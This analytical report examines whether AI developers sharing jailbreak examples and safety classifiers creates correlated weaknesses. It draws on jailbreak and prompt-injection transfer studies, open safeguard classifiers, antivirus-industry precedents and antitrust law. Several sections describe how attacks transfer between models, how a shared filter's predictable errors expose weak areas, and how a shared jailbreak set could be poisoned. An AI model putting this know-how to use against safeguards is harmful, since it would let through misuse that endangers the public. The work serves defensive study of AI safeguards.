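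The team first tried the measure on programs that recognise handwritten digits. It trained 20 varied classifiers on 240,000 images labelled by a single teacher model. After this training, substantially fewer attacks were enough to break 85% of the classifiers, even though each one was about as hard to break on its own as before. Companies that trained separate filters on one shared set of labelled data would be in a roughly similar position, and testing each filter by itself might not reveal that the group had become easier to break.

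The main experiment used language models. The team trained two pools on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. At each stage it measured the average number of attacks needed to get a harmful answer from every model in the pool:

| Stage | Eight models from five developers | Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 5.408 | 3.258 |
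| After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 4.072 | 3.072 |
| After further training on Claude Opus's outputs | 3.824 | 1.728 |

By the end, the attacker needed 29% fewer attacks to break every model in the pool of eight and 47% fewer to break every model in the pool of six. A single attack was nearly always enough to break three of the six.

Some of this decline may have a simpler cause. Training a model on new material, even harmless material, often weakens its refusals, and a pool of weaker models takes fewer attacks to break whether or not the models share weaknesses. A third pool, of ten small models, provides some evidence against this explanation. Its SAR for 85% of the models fell by 15.0%, while the models' average resistance to separate attacks fell by only 5.3%. But Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared each pool with its own earlier state. A comparison with models that had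 each learned from a different teacher would have shown more clearly how much the common teacher mattered. The six models in the smaller pool also had no safety training initially, so their result is weak evidence about safeguards.

These were all open models, and the main attacks relied on full access to them, which outsiders don't have with ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers report the same trend for an attack that uses only the models' written replies. None of the models had a filter around it. Companies that sell frontier models also try to stop rivals from training on their outputs, so their models are probably less alike than the experiment's models were after training.

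### Classifiers that anyone can download

Some companies already use the same filter, because Meta, Google, OpenAI and others have released safeguard classifiers that anyone can use. These are the closest thing to a shared classifier now in operation.

Meta's Llama Guard is the easiest shared filter to trace. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare sells a feature called Guardrails, which checks prompts and responses passing between a customer and their chosen AI model. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations* names Llama Guard 3 8B as the classifier behind it. Radwan and Deschamps report in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that Cloudflare also added moderation "Built with Llama" to its firewall for AI applications. In 2024, the data company Snowflake described Llama Guard 2 as the filter for every model available through one of its AI functions,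 although that may no longer apply. Businesses that picked different language models, partly to avoid depending on one supplier, can therefore end up with the same filter.

Cloudflare customers who use Guardrails also share the limits of its classifier. Cloudflare's documentation lists eight supported languages for the classifier, so customers who serve speakers of Arabic or Chinese probably all have the same gap in protection. If a customer has set Guardrails to block at least one category of content and the classifier doesn't respond, Cloudflare blocks the request, even if it is harmless. An outage of the classifier could therefore stop the AI products of many unrelated businesses at once.

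OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that the model takes a customer's written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. Two companies with different policies can therefore get different verdicts on the same prompt. But both rely on the same model to interpret the prompt and the policy, so a prompt that the model misinterprets might get past both of them.

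OpenAI developed its open-weight safety model with ROOST, a non-profit that builds free safety tools. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox formed ROOST with $27 million. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* (2025) calls the model a core component of OpenAI's own safety systems. If so, attackers can download a model closely related to a filter that OpenAI uses, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that practising on a closely related model helps. However, there is no public evidence that rival frontier developers run the same classifier in front of their main models.

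Classifiers with different names may also share training data or base models. *TRACE* (2026) lists the public dataset HH-RLHF as a training source for both Google's ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard, alongside each company's private data. NVIDIA built its NemotronGuard on a Llama model. *TRACE* also lists the classifiers PolyGuard and Octopus as built on the same generation of Alibaba's Qwen.

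*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared several of these classifiers on 1,445 prompts, which covered 12 kinds of attack and included harmless requests.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 78.0% | 91.8% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 32.2% | 95.9% |
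| Llama Guard, several versions (Meta) | 4.5% to 21.8% | 97% to 99% |

The Llama Guard versions must have missed many of the same prompts. Even if the best and worst versions caught completely different ones, both would have missed 73.7% of the harmful prompts. The averages show little about whether classifiers from different developers miss the same prompts. WildGuard missed 22.0% of the harmful prompts, and the best Llama Guard version caught 21.8%. Adding Llama Guard to WildGuard could leave almost no harmful prompts undetected if it caught nearly all the ones WildGuard missed, or achieve nothing if it caught only prompts that WildGuard also caught. Someone would have to publish the results for each prompt to distinguish these cases.

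One test hints at a common gap in detecting misinformation. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), the largest ShieldGemma flagged between 0% and 6% of misinformation prompts, depending on the language, about as poor a result as the first Llama Guard's. Llama Guard 3 did much better, so Meta seems to have narrowed the gap since. Low scores can also reflect differences in policy. According to the model description on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, developers build each classifier for their own rules, so it will do best on tests that follow those rules. Two classifiers may therefore both pass a text because neither developer meant to block it.

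These classifiers' mistakes follow patterns. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested whether other language models could predict, from outside, when a classifier's verdict was wrong. For IBM's Granite Guardian, the best family of methods was right about whether a verdict was correct 25.8 percentage points more often than a user who always trusted the verdicts. For a stronger classifier built on OpenAI's open model, the gain was 13.6 points. Defenders could use such predictions to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer, but attackers could also use them to look for the classifier's weak areas.

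### The same attacks on rival companies' models

Companies' deployed safeguards differ greatly in strength. In a public contest in breaking AI models, held by the firm Gray Swan in the second half of November 2026, attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, compared with 11.4% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In the firm's separate test with requests about chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of breaking Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Earlier models varied even more. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* reported success rates from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small model from the French company Mistral, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold.

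Such gaps don't prove that the companies' safeguards have different weaknesses, because a weak safeguard may fail against every attack that gets past a strong one, plus many more. Finding out whether they share weaknesses requires running the same attacks on both.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public data of this kind, from another Gray Swan contest. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in an email, file or web page so that an AI agent obeys them while working for somebody else. To succeed, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final message to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from nine companies, and 8,648 succeeded. The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models.

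| Model that the attacks had originally broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Just over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the hardest model to break in the contest, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. The attacks that broke it transferred to every other model at high rates, even though an attack often failed on a second try against the model it had broken. Attacks that broke the weaker models rarely worked on the strongest.

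An extreme version of this pattern would favor a common filter. Suppose five companies' safeguards miss 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of attacks, and every attack that gets past one company's safeguards also gets past all the weaker ones. Then 10% of attacks get past at least one company, and 2% get past all five. If every company adopted the strongest safeguards, the first figure would fall to 2% and the second would stay the same. The companies would lose no protection, because the weaker safeguards never stop an attack that the strongest ones miss.

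The contest results are far from this extreme. Each of the other models resisted between 19% and 56% of the attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, although some of that resistance was probably luck. The table also shows that the effect of sharing depends heavily on whose safeguards become the common ones. Very few of the attacks that beat OpenAI's models worked on Opus, so if Anthropic had replaced its own defences with OpenAI's, it would have been exposed to attacks it currently stops.

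These numbers have limitations. Only 44 of the attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which probably makes transfer look more common than it is. Four participants wrote nearly all of the attacks in the most widely successful families, including a set of 63 near-identical attacks that collectively worked on nine models. The results also concern agents obeying hidden instructions, which is a different problem from chatbots explaining how to make weapons. Companies' dedicated filters for weapons requests had little to do with the result.

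An earlier contest, held in spring 2025, had broadly similar results. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reported that attacks on stronger models again transferred well to weaker ones. Models from the same company tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. This suggests that a company's data and methods affect which attacks its models miss, and pooling makes data and methods more alike across companies. The researchers warned of correlated failures across different AI systems.

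Two other studies found much less transfer. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether attackers could get AI agents to make payments that their rules forbade, and ran every attack on all 14 models. Of 2,809 attacks at the middle levels of difficulty, 83 succeeded against at least one model. Of these, 43 worked on only one model, and none worked on more than five.

Even so, the failures overlapped far more than they would by chance. There were 140 failures in all, counting each model that an attack beat as a separate failure. If these had been spread independently over the attacks and models, only about three attacks would have beaten two or more models, but 40 did. An attack that beats one model can therefore be unlikely to beat the next and still be many times more likely to do so than an ordinary attack. A company deciding whether to give up its own filter should care that most attacks that beat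 its rivals would have failed against it, but also that its safeguards and theirs don't fail independently.

The other study, *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), compared four generations of Google's open Gemma models. It found that attacks developed against one generation drew harmful answers from that generation 12.3% to 33.7% of the time, but from another generation only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. These transfer rates are low for models from the same company, and they conflict somewhat with the contest's finding about such models.

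The measured transfer rate depended heavily on what counted as success. When the researchers counted every response that wasn't a refusal, transfer into Gemma 1 rose to about 50%, but a model may sound compliant and still give a vague, wrong or harmless answer. The first version of the Gemma study had reported the higher figures as its transfer rates. Angell and colleagues ran into the same problem and warn that weak automated judges greatly exaggerate transfer. Older claims that jailbreaks work on every model therefore deserve some suspicion, unless somebody checked the content of the answers.

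Together, the studies suggest that how much companies' safeguards share weaknesses depends on the strength of the attack. Ordinary attacks mostly fail when someone tries them on another company's model, so the current variety of safeguards protects people against them. The rare attacks that beat the best-defended model tend to work on many other models too, and variety helps much less against those.

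### Measuring the overlap between closed systems

Nobody has published a comparison of several frontier companies' complete safeguards, including filters, on requests about weapons or serious cybercrime. Companies also differ in how much they disclose about their designs. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had outlined how their classifiers worked, Google DeepMind had said almost nothing about its own, and xAI had mentioned "filters" without explaining them. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments.

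A useful test would start with attacks that have already beaten one company. Suppose two companies' safeguards each miss 0.5% of attacks. If they fail independently, a tester would need about 40,000 random attacks to expect one that beats both. Taking 200 attacks that have already beaten company A and running them on company B would require far less testing. About one would get through if the safeguards fail independently, compared with about 100 if the correlation between their failures were 0.5. The tester would then run attacks that have beaten B on A, because the contest results show that transfer can be high in one direction and almost absent in the other.

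Testers would have to test the companies' models on the same days. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores change from day to day, which it attributes to changes in the safeguards around them. If a company fixed a weakness between two tests, the companies' safeguards would look more different than they were. Testers would also need to check that the answers contain real help and to run each attack several times, since many work only some of the time.

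The companies would have to supply a record of which layer stopped each attack, because outsiders can't see this. If two companies have very similar refusal training but very different filters, a common filter would remove most of the variety in their safeguards. If their filters already miss the same prompts and the variety lies in the models, a common filter would remove much less of it.

Some of the data for a first attempt already exists. After the contest on hidden instructions, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Either institute could use the reruns to find the fewest attacks needed to break, say, ten of the 13 models in each scenario, which would give an upper limit on SAR for a pool of mostly closed models. For jailbreaks,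 FAR.AI could count how many of the random attacks that broke Grok 4.5 also broke Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compare that count with the one or so expected by chance.

Companies that try a common classifier could measure its effect by running the same attacks before and after installing it, then comparing how many get through at each company and how many get through at all of them. If fewer get through at each company and no more get through at all of them, the classifier has made the companies safer without making them fail together more often. They would need to repeat the test some months later, once attackers have had time to study the classifier.

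## What antivirus signatures and browser blocklists show

Antivirus companies have shared malware samples with their competitors for decades while selling separate detectors, much as members of the Frontier Model Forum now share jailbreaks. Some have also copied each other's verdicts on which files are malicious, and some have sent updates that disabled their customers' computers. Researchers have measured how often antivirus products fail together in far more detail than anyone has for AI safeguards.

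### From a sample to a signature

An antivirus engine is the part of a security product that decides whether a file is malware, or software designed to do harm. An antivirus company's lab collects samples from customers' computers, other companies and honeypots, computers that researchers leave open to attract attacks. The lab receives far more files than its staff can examine, so software sorts them first. According to the antivirus company ESET (2011), a lab might assume that a sample needs closer analysis if more than one scanner already flags it. The lab then runs the file on an isolated computer or takes it apart, and writes a signature for it. A careful lab tests the signature on a large collection of harmless files before adding it to the next update. Customers' computers download these updates automatically, often several times a day.

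VirusTotal, a website that Google bought in 2012, lets anyone upload a file and see how dozens of antivirus engines label it. It also sends files to the companies whose engines missed them. In its early years, some companies received as many as 10,000 files a day.

A company can therefore get both the sample and its competitors' opinions of it. If it analyses the sample and writes its own signature, it is pooling examples, but if it adopts the majority opinion without examining the file, it is in effect using a shared list, even though no one has set one up.

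### How often engines miss the same malware

Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, used VirusTotal to measure how much a second antivirus engine helps. They took 1,599 samples that honeypots had collected between February and August 2008 and sent each one to 32 engines every day for about a month. The engines missed 11.6% of these submissions in total. The best engine missed fewer than three in 10,000, and the worst missed about 98%. No single engine detected every sample every time, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs did when a detection by either engine counted.

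In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) removed the six worst antivirus engines, because no sensible administrator would have chosen them, and analysed the other 26. Of the 325 possible pairs, 80 caught everything, as did just over half of the groups of three. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) reported that the average pair missed about a tenth as much as the average single engine.

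This is a large improvement, but it would have been larger if the engines had failed independently. The published ranges imply that the 26 engines missed less than 4.4% of submissions on average. With independent failures, a pair would have missed at most about a twenty-third as many submissions as a single engine. The real pairs missed more than twice as many as independence predicts.

*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study with 922 newer malware samples, collected in August 2012, and found more overlap. It again left out the worst engines.

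| | Samples from 2008 | Samples from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Pairs that caught everything | 25% | Under 12% |
| Groups of three that caught everything | 52% | Under 24% |
| Group size at which over half of the groups caught everything | 3 | 6 |
| Group size at which every group caught everything | 15 | 32 |

The 35 engines in the last row missed only 0.3% of submissions on average. If their failures had been independent, the researchers would probably never have seen a sample that got past more than three of them on the same day, but they found malware that got past as many as 31. This may be partly because some samples were new to every lab. In that case, sharing wouldn't have caused the overlap, and faster sharing would have shortened it.

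Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, puts more of the blame on sharing. Frei worked for the security-testing firm NSS Labs and used exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of a software flaw. Thirteen antivirus products each missed 45.4% of the exploits on average. Both products in a pair missed 26.0% on average, compared with about 21% if their failures were independent. That test used only 43 exploits. Network devices such as firewalls faced about 1,500 or more in each test. They missed 5.8% alone and 0.8% in pairs, compared with about 0.3% if their failures were independent.

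The correlation between the network devices' failures was a little under 0.1, by the formula for two filters given earlier. Even this small correlation more than doubled the number of exploits that got past two devices. In the 2013 test, eight exploits got past all nine firewalls, although a model that assumed independent failures predicted that none would get past more than three.

Frei's explanation is that most vendors have the same gaps because they use the same sources of threat intelligence. This is plausible and directly relevant to AI companies that share a repository of jailbreaks, but Frei did not test it by comparing vendors that used the same sources with vendors that didn't. Some exploits may simply be hard for every vendor to detect, like the difficult cases in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

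Sharing samples has not made the engines identical. Among the 160 samples from 2008 that engines missed most often, different engines tended to miss different ones, and they took different amounts of time to start detecting them. Bishop and colleagues suggest that companies prioritise different malware when writing signatures. An organisation that runs two engines is exposed to a piece of malware only until the faster company has written a signature for it.

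Recent data show the same mix of agreement and shared misses. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware, reports that more than 42 engines detected even the hardest samples of the Cookiethief family, while some samples of another family, Gigabud, went undetected by every engine.

### Engines that follow one another

Engines may also agree because companies copy one another. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) reviews the earlier research. In one of the first systematic evaluations, Mohaisen and Alrawi noticed that many engines' results followed those of a leading product, and they suspected copying or sharing. A later study of 734,000 programs and about 80 engines found some groups of engines with closely matching results but no overall consensus.

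*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tracked the labels that 65 engines on VirusTotal gave to 14,423 files, which users had just uploaded for the first time and which the engines rescanned daily for over a year. Sixteen of the engines fell into five groups whose members gave almost identical labels and changed them at almost the same times.

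The largest group had six engines, including those of Bitdefender, ESET and G Data. On average, each pair of engines in the group matched almost perfectly on 98% of the files. Licensing explains some of this, because several companies sell products that run Bitdefender's engine. About half the files also had no detections at the start, which makes agreement easier, but the other 49 engines scanned the same files and matched less closely.

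The researchers then looked at which engines changed their labels first. If one engine changed its label and another made the same change within a week, they counted the second as influenced by the first. F-Secure and three other engines often followed the rest, whereas Ikarus had the most influence on changes to a malicious label. The timing doesn't prove that one company copied another, since both may respond to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

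Companies can also make the same mistake without copying each other. Zhu and colleagues made 80 files by running two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting program, through tools that scramble code to protect it from inspection. About three quarters of the antivirus engines flagged at least some of these files as malware, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of the files. Many engines probably treated scrambling itself as a sign of malware. AI filters could similarly learn to treat an unusual format as a sign of a jailbreak, even when the request is harmless.

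These connections matter to users who try to limit false positives by blocking a file only when two of three engines flag it. In Bishop and colleagues' data, this rule still reduced misses about fivefold compared with a single engine, while blocking a file when either of two engines flagged it reduced them tenfold. But if one engine has copied another, the second vote adds no independent evidence. AI companies that rely on a second company to confirm an entry would have the same problem, unless that company tested the entry itself.

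### Harmless files that spread as malware

Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, suspected that competitors were copying its verdicts and set a trap for them. It created 20 harmless programs, added false detections for ten of them to its own engine, and uploaded the files to VirusTotal. Ten days later, by Kaspersky's count, up to 14 other companies were flagging files from the marked ten. ESET's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) argued that this sounded worse than it was. Several companies had flagged only one or two of the files, and one had merely called them "suspicious", which ESET thought defensible as a temporary label. (ESET hadn't flagged any.)

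Kaspersky was itself the source of a similar mistake that spring. Its engine began to label a harmless test file from the Spanish company Panda Security as Bredolab, a real piece of malware. Panda Security's *Automated false positives* lists the engines that flagged the file over the following days, many of them under the same wrong name. Two labs might both mistake a harmless file for malware, but they would be unlikely to choose the same irrelevant name unless one had seen the other's label. Panda Security (2010) acknowledged that Kaspersky had removed its signature by early June.

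Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a more open version of the test, sending out two slightly modified files with a note that they were clean. A week later, almost half of the antivirus products on the market in 2012 detected them as infected, according to *Antivirus Makers Are Really Just a Herd of Sheep, Dr.Web Experiment Shows*. The figure comes from Boris Sharov, the company's chief executive, who had an interest in making competitors look careless.

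If companies copy each other's detections without checking them, someone can deliberately plant false ones. In August 2015, a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News described allegations by two former Kaspersky employees that the company had run a secret campaign to do this to Microsoft, AVG and other rivals. Schneier's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?* quotes the central claim that engineers added bad code to copies of common software and sent them anonymously to VirusTotal. If a doctored copy looked enough like the original, a competitor's engine might delete the original from its customers' computers. The former employees said Microsoft was a target partly because many smaller companies followed its lead.

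Kaspersky denied running such a campaign, and the accusers remained anonymous. The evidence that somebody ran one is stronger. Dennis Batchelder, who led Microsoft's malware research, told Reuters that in 2013 Microsoft's product had quarantined harmless printer software because it resembled a doctored file, and that his staff then found thousands of doctored files. He did not say who had made them.

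A shared collection of jailbreaks could have the same problem. A member might add harmless prompts labeled as dangerous, or surround a real jailbreak with ordinary questions about vaccines so that companies that train on it start refusing those questions. A company that tests each example on its own model is fairly well protected against the first trick, because it would see that the responses are harmless. The second is harder to catch, because the test would show that the jailbreak works.

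### Updates that failed everywhere at once

When malware gets past 31 engines, the attacker has evaded them by finding something all the defenders miss. The industry's worst accidents involved no attacker. Some happened because a company added a wrong entry to its list. In others, the update that carried the list crashed the software, though the list itself was not at fault.

On 31 January 2009, Google mistakenly added a single slash to the list of dangerous web addresses that its search engine used to warn users. The software read the slash as matching every address, so search results warned that every site might harm the user's computer. Google sent out list updates in stages, but this one reached all its servers in about 13 minutes, too quickly for staff to stop it. They then replaced the list, and the problem lasted about 40 minutes for any one user.

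Google also runs Safe Browsing, a blocklist that Chrome, Firefox and Safari all check before they open a page, so switching between them doesn't avoid its mistakes. In October 2025 the developers of Immich, a free program for storing photos, found that Google had marked an entire domain of theirs as dangerous. They appealed and Google lifted the warning, but it came back when they put up new test pages. A small developer can do little about such a warning except appeal again.

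McAfee's wrong entry of 21 April 2010 was harder to undo. An update to its antivirus product mistook svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, for a virus. On computers running one common version of Windows XP, the product removed or isolated the file. The computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals had to postpone elective surgery.

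McAfee withdrew the update within hours, but computers without a network connection couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. McAfee estimated that the error affected less than half a percent of its business customers. It blamed testing that had not covered that combination of its product and Windows.

CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was a software crash, not a wrong verdict about what was malicious. Its security software receives small files that describe new attack methods to look for. One new file referred to a twenty-first data field, but the software supplied only 20. The software crashed when it tried to read the missing field, and because it ran in the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the file because of a separate bug. Earlier files of this type had caused no trouble because they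 didn't use the twenty-first field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many were at airlines, banks and hospitals, the sort of concentration Geer and colleagues had warned about. Many of the computers crashed again each time they started, so somebody had to delete the file by hand. It took about ten days to get nearly all of them working.

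An accident at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025 is the closest to what AI companies might face, because it involved a machine-learning classifier. Cloudflare uses the classifier to tell human website visitors from bots, and every few minutes it sends its whole network a new file listing the features the classifier uses. A change to a database filled the file with duplicate entries and roughly doubled its size. The software crashed because the file exceeded a fixed limit on the number of features. Many websites were unreachable for about three hours, as were ChatGPT and Claude for many users.

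Some of Cloudflare's customers were on an older version of its software, which kept running but scored every visitor as a bot. Their websites blocked real people if they were set to block bots. The same bad file caused an outage for some customers and many false positives for others.

### What the companies changed

Security companies now put more effort into recognising harmless files. After the 2010 accident, McAfee promised to run extra tests on updates that affect critical system files, and to keep a list of such files that its product should never remove. In 2015 VirusTotal began collecting known good files directly from software makers so it could warn antivirus companies when their engines flagged one. Its work with Microsoft, the first to take part, led to over 6,000 false positives being fixed in about a week.

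VirusTotal also acted against companies that took more than they contributed. From 2016, it required any company that received other engines' verdicts to make its own engine available on the public site. This made it harder to build a product entirely on others' work, but a company with its own engine could still copy other engines' verdicts.

The main remedy for a bad update is staged release, in which a company sends the update to a few computers and watches them for trouble before sending it to the rest. CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main software, but it sent the small detection files to everyone at once because they were supposed to be urgent. It now stages those files too, and gives customers some control over when they arrive. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring security companies in its partner programme for Windows to release updates gradually.

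If CrowdStrike had staged its release by sending the file to 1% of computers and waiting an hour, a rough estimate is that about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million, assuming that staff had noticed the crashes and stopped the release. But the other 99% would have had to wait an hour for protection. Staging does nothing if each stage is too short for anyone to react, as Google found in 2009. It also has to cover every route by which a change can reach customers. Less than three weeks after its November outage, Cloudflare had another one, which affected about 28% of the web traffic it handled. The change had gone out through a configuration system that did not yet release changes gradually.

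Staged release and tests on harmless files don't help against evasion, because an update that fails to recognise new malware causes no visible problems on the first 1% of computers that receive it. Organisations that worry about evasion need a second engine that misses different malware, or faster signature updates.

How much protection sharing has added is less clear. Bishop and colleagues write that VirusTotal's sharing improves detection rates across engines. This is plausible, because a company can hardly write a signature for malware it has never seen. But nobody has compared companies that receive shared samples with similar companies that don't. The engines' high detection rates are consistent with a large benefit from sharing, but each company's own research must explain part of them.

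### What carries over to AI filters

Members of a pool should share the attack itself and check the sender's label. Antivirus companies that analysed samples themselves kept different strengths, while those that copied labels repeated each other's mistakes, including wrong names. If company A sends company B a prompt template, B should record whether it reproduced the attack or relied on A's label. A third company that sees both names on the entry would then know whether B had checked the attack independently.

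Shared samples are still useful after a company has blocked them. Gashi and colleagues found one engine that stopped detecting 586 of the 1,599 samples after it had caught them, possibly because its makers had deleted signatures to reduce false positives. An AI company that retrains a classifier could lose old protections in the same way. It could use the pooled jailbreaks as a permanent test and refuse to release any version that lets through jailbreaks the classifier used to block.

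Staged release should be easier for AI companies than it was for CrowdStrike. Their filters run on their own servers, so they can try an update on 1% of requests and restore the old version within minutes, without sending technicians to anyone's computer. The delay would usually do little harm. In the earlier example of five companies that share a jailbreak, a day of staging would lengthen the attacker's window from 12 days to 13. If several companies used one central filter, however, the operator should also stage updates by company, so that a bad update reaches one company before the others.

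A company also has to decide what happens when a filter stops working. Blocking every request, as Cloudflare's Guardrails can, is safer for questions about weapons but would shut out honest users. A company that also runs its own filter could keep serving people until the shared one works again.

Testing on harmless material works less well for AI filters than for antivirus signatures. Microsoft can confirm that svchost.exe, the file McAfee wrongly flagged, is genuine, but no one can confirm that a prompt is harmless. A virologist and an attacker may send the same words. AI companies can still collect ordinary questions about biology and programming and check that a new filter allows nearly all of them, which would catch an error as crude as Google's mistaken "/" entry.

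AI companies have one advantage over antivirus companies. A malware writer can buy every major antivirus product and test a new file against them in private, but an attacker can test privately against an AI company's classifier only if the company releases it or a copy leaks.

AI companies may be tempted to copy one another, much as antivirus companies are. Antivirus companies advertise their detection rates, and the easiest way to raise one is to flag whatever a respected competitor flags. AI companies now face public rankings of how easily testers can jailbreak their models. If those rankings count missed attacks but not wrongly refused requests, a company could improve its position by blocking everything its rivals block, without checking whether the rivals were right.

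## What competition law allows

AI companies compete for the same customers, so their lawyers have to examine any arrangement for sharing safeguards. American law gives competitors fairly wide latitude to exchange technical facts but is much stricter about agreements on what to sell and to whom. For example, antivirus companies rarely break competition law by copying each other's verdicts without talking, but they might if they agree to block the same things.

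### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but it doesn't apply to a company acting alone. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court held that a company may generally choose whom it deals with. If Anthropic bans a customer and OpenAI bans the same customer the next day, they could violate Section 1 only if they agreed to do so. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), similar behaviour alone is not enough to sustain a lawsuit.

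*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) describes two ways courts judge agreements between companies. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal *per se*. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that they harmed competition, and the companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, for instance by making a product better or cheaper, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

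A safety benefit may not justify an agreement that restricts competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering leads to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to weigh public safety against the loss of competition. AI companies that restrict competition could expect the same ruling. But they can argue that sharing jailbreaks improves each company's product and so benefits competition.

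The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, and the department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes. Customers and competitors can also sue for three times their losses. This is one reason company lawyers are cautious even about arrangements that would probably survive in court.

Exchanging information is not illegal *per se*, but competitors get into legal trouble when they exchange information that helps them raise prices together. Crowell's *DOJ Withdraws “Safety Zones” for Information Sharing and Other Collaborations* notes that the Supreme Court's 1925 decision in *Maple Flooring* is still good law. It allowed companies to exchange statistics on past prices that did not identify customers. But in February 2026 the Justice Department told a court that such exchanges are not presumed lawful even when the information is aggregated, anonymous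 and backward-looking, according to McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with statement of interest*.

A 1925 case is closer to what AI companies do. Cement makers let builders reserve cement at a fixed price for a particular job. Some builders reserved cement for the same job from several makers and, if prices rose, took more than they needed. The makers began telling each other about these contracts and exchanging lists of customers who had not paid their bills. The Supreme Court allowed both practices because the companies were protecting themselves against fraud and had not agreed on how to treat any customer.

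If they had agreed to stop supplying the builders on the list, they would have risked a claim of group boycott, an agreement among competitors to refuse to deal with someone. A boycott is most likely to be illegal *per se* when the companies use market power, or control of something a competitor needs, to shut that competitor out. Courts usually judge other boycotts under the rule of reason.

### From shared examples to joint refusals

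No court appears to have ruled on a shared database of AI safeguards, so the middle column of this table is a prediction based on the general rules of competition law.

| What the companies do | Likely treatment in the United States | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Send each other examples of attacks | Rule of reason, with very low risk | Adding details of unreleased products or business plans |
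| Send each other signatures | Rule of reason, with very low risk | Agreeing that everyone must block each match |
| Run the same trained classifier | Rule of reason, with low to moderate risk | Agreeing on thresholds, or promising not to build rival filters |
| All refuse the customers on a common list | Group boycott, and possibly illegal *per se* | Listing a competitor |
| All refuse a certain kind of request | Agreement to limit what they sell | Refusing requests that many honest customers would pay for |

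If company A sends company B a prompt template that defeats its safeguards, B learns almost nothing about A's prices or customers, and it then decides for itself what to do. The main precaution is to remove commercial information, such as the name of a model that A hasn't announced.

A common classifier needs more care because companies compete partly on how their filters behave. A programmer who is tired of false positives from Claude Fable 5 can switch to a model with a narrower safety margin, but would lose that option if the companies agreed on one margin. Companies can preserve most of this competition if each sets its own threshold and remains free to use other filters.

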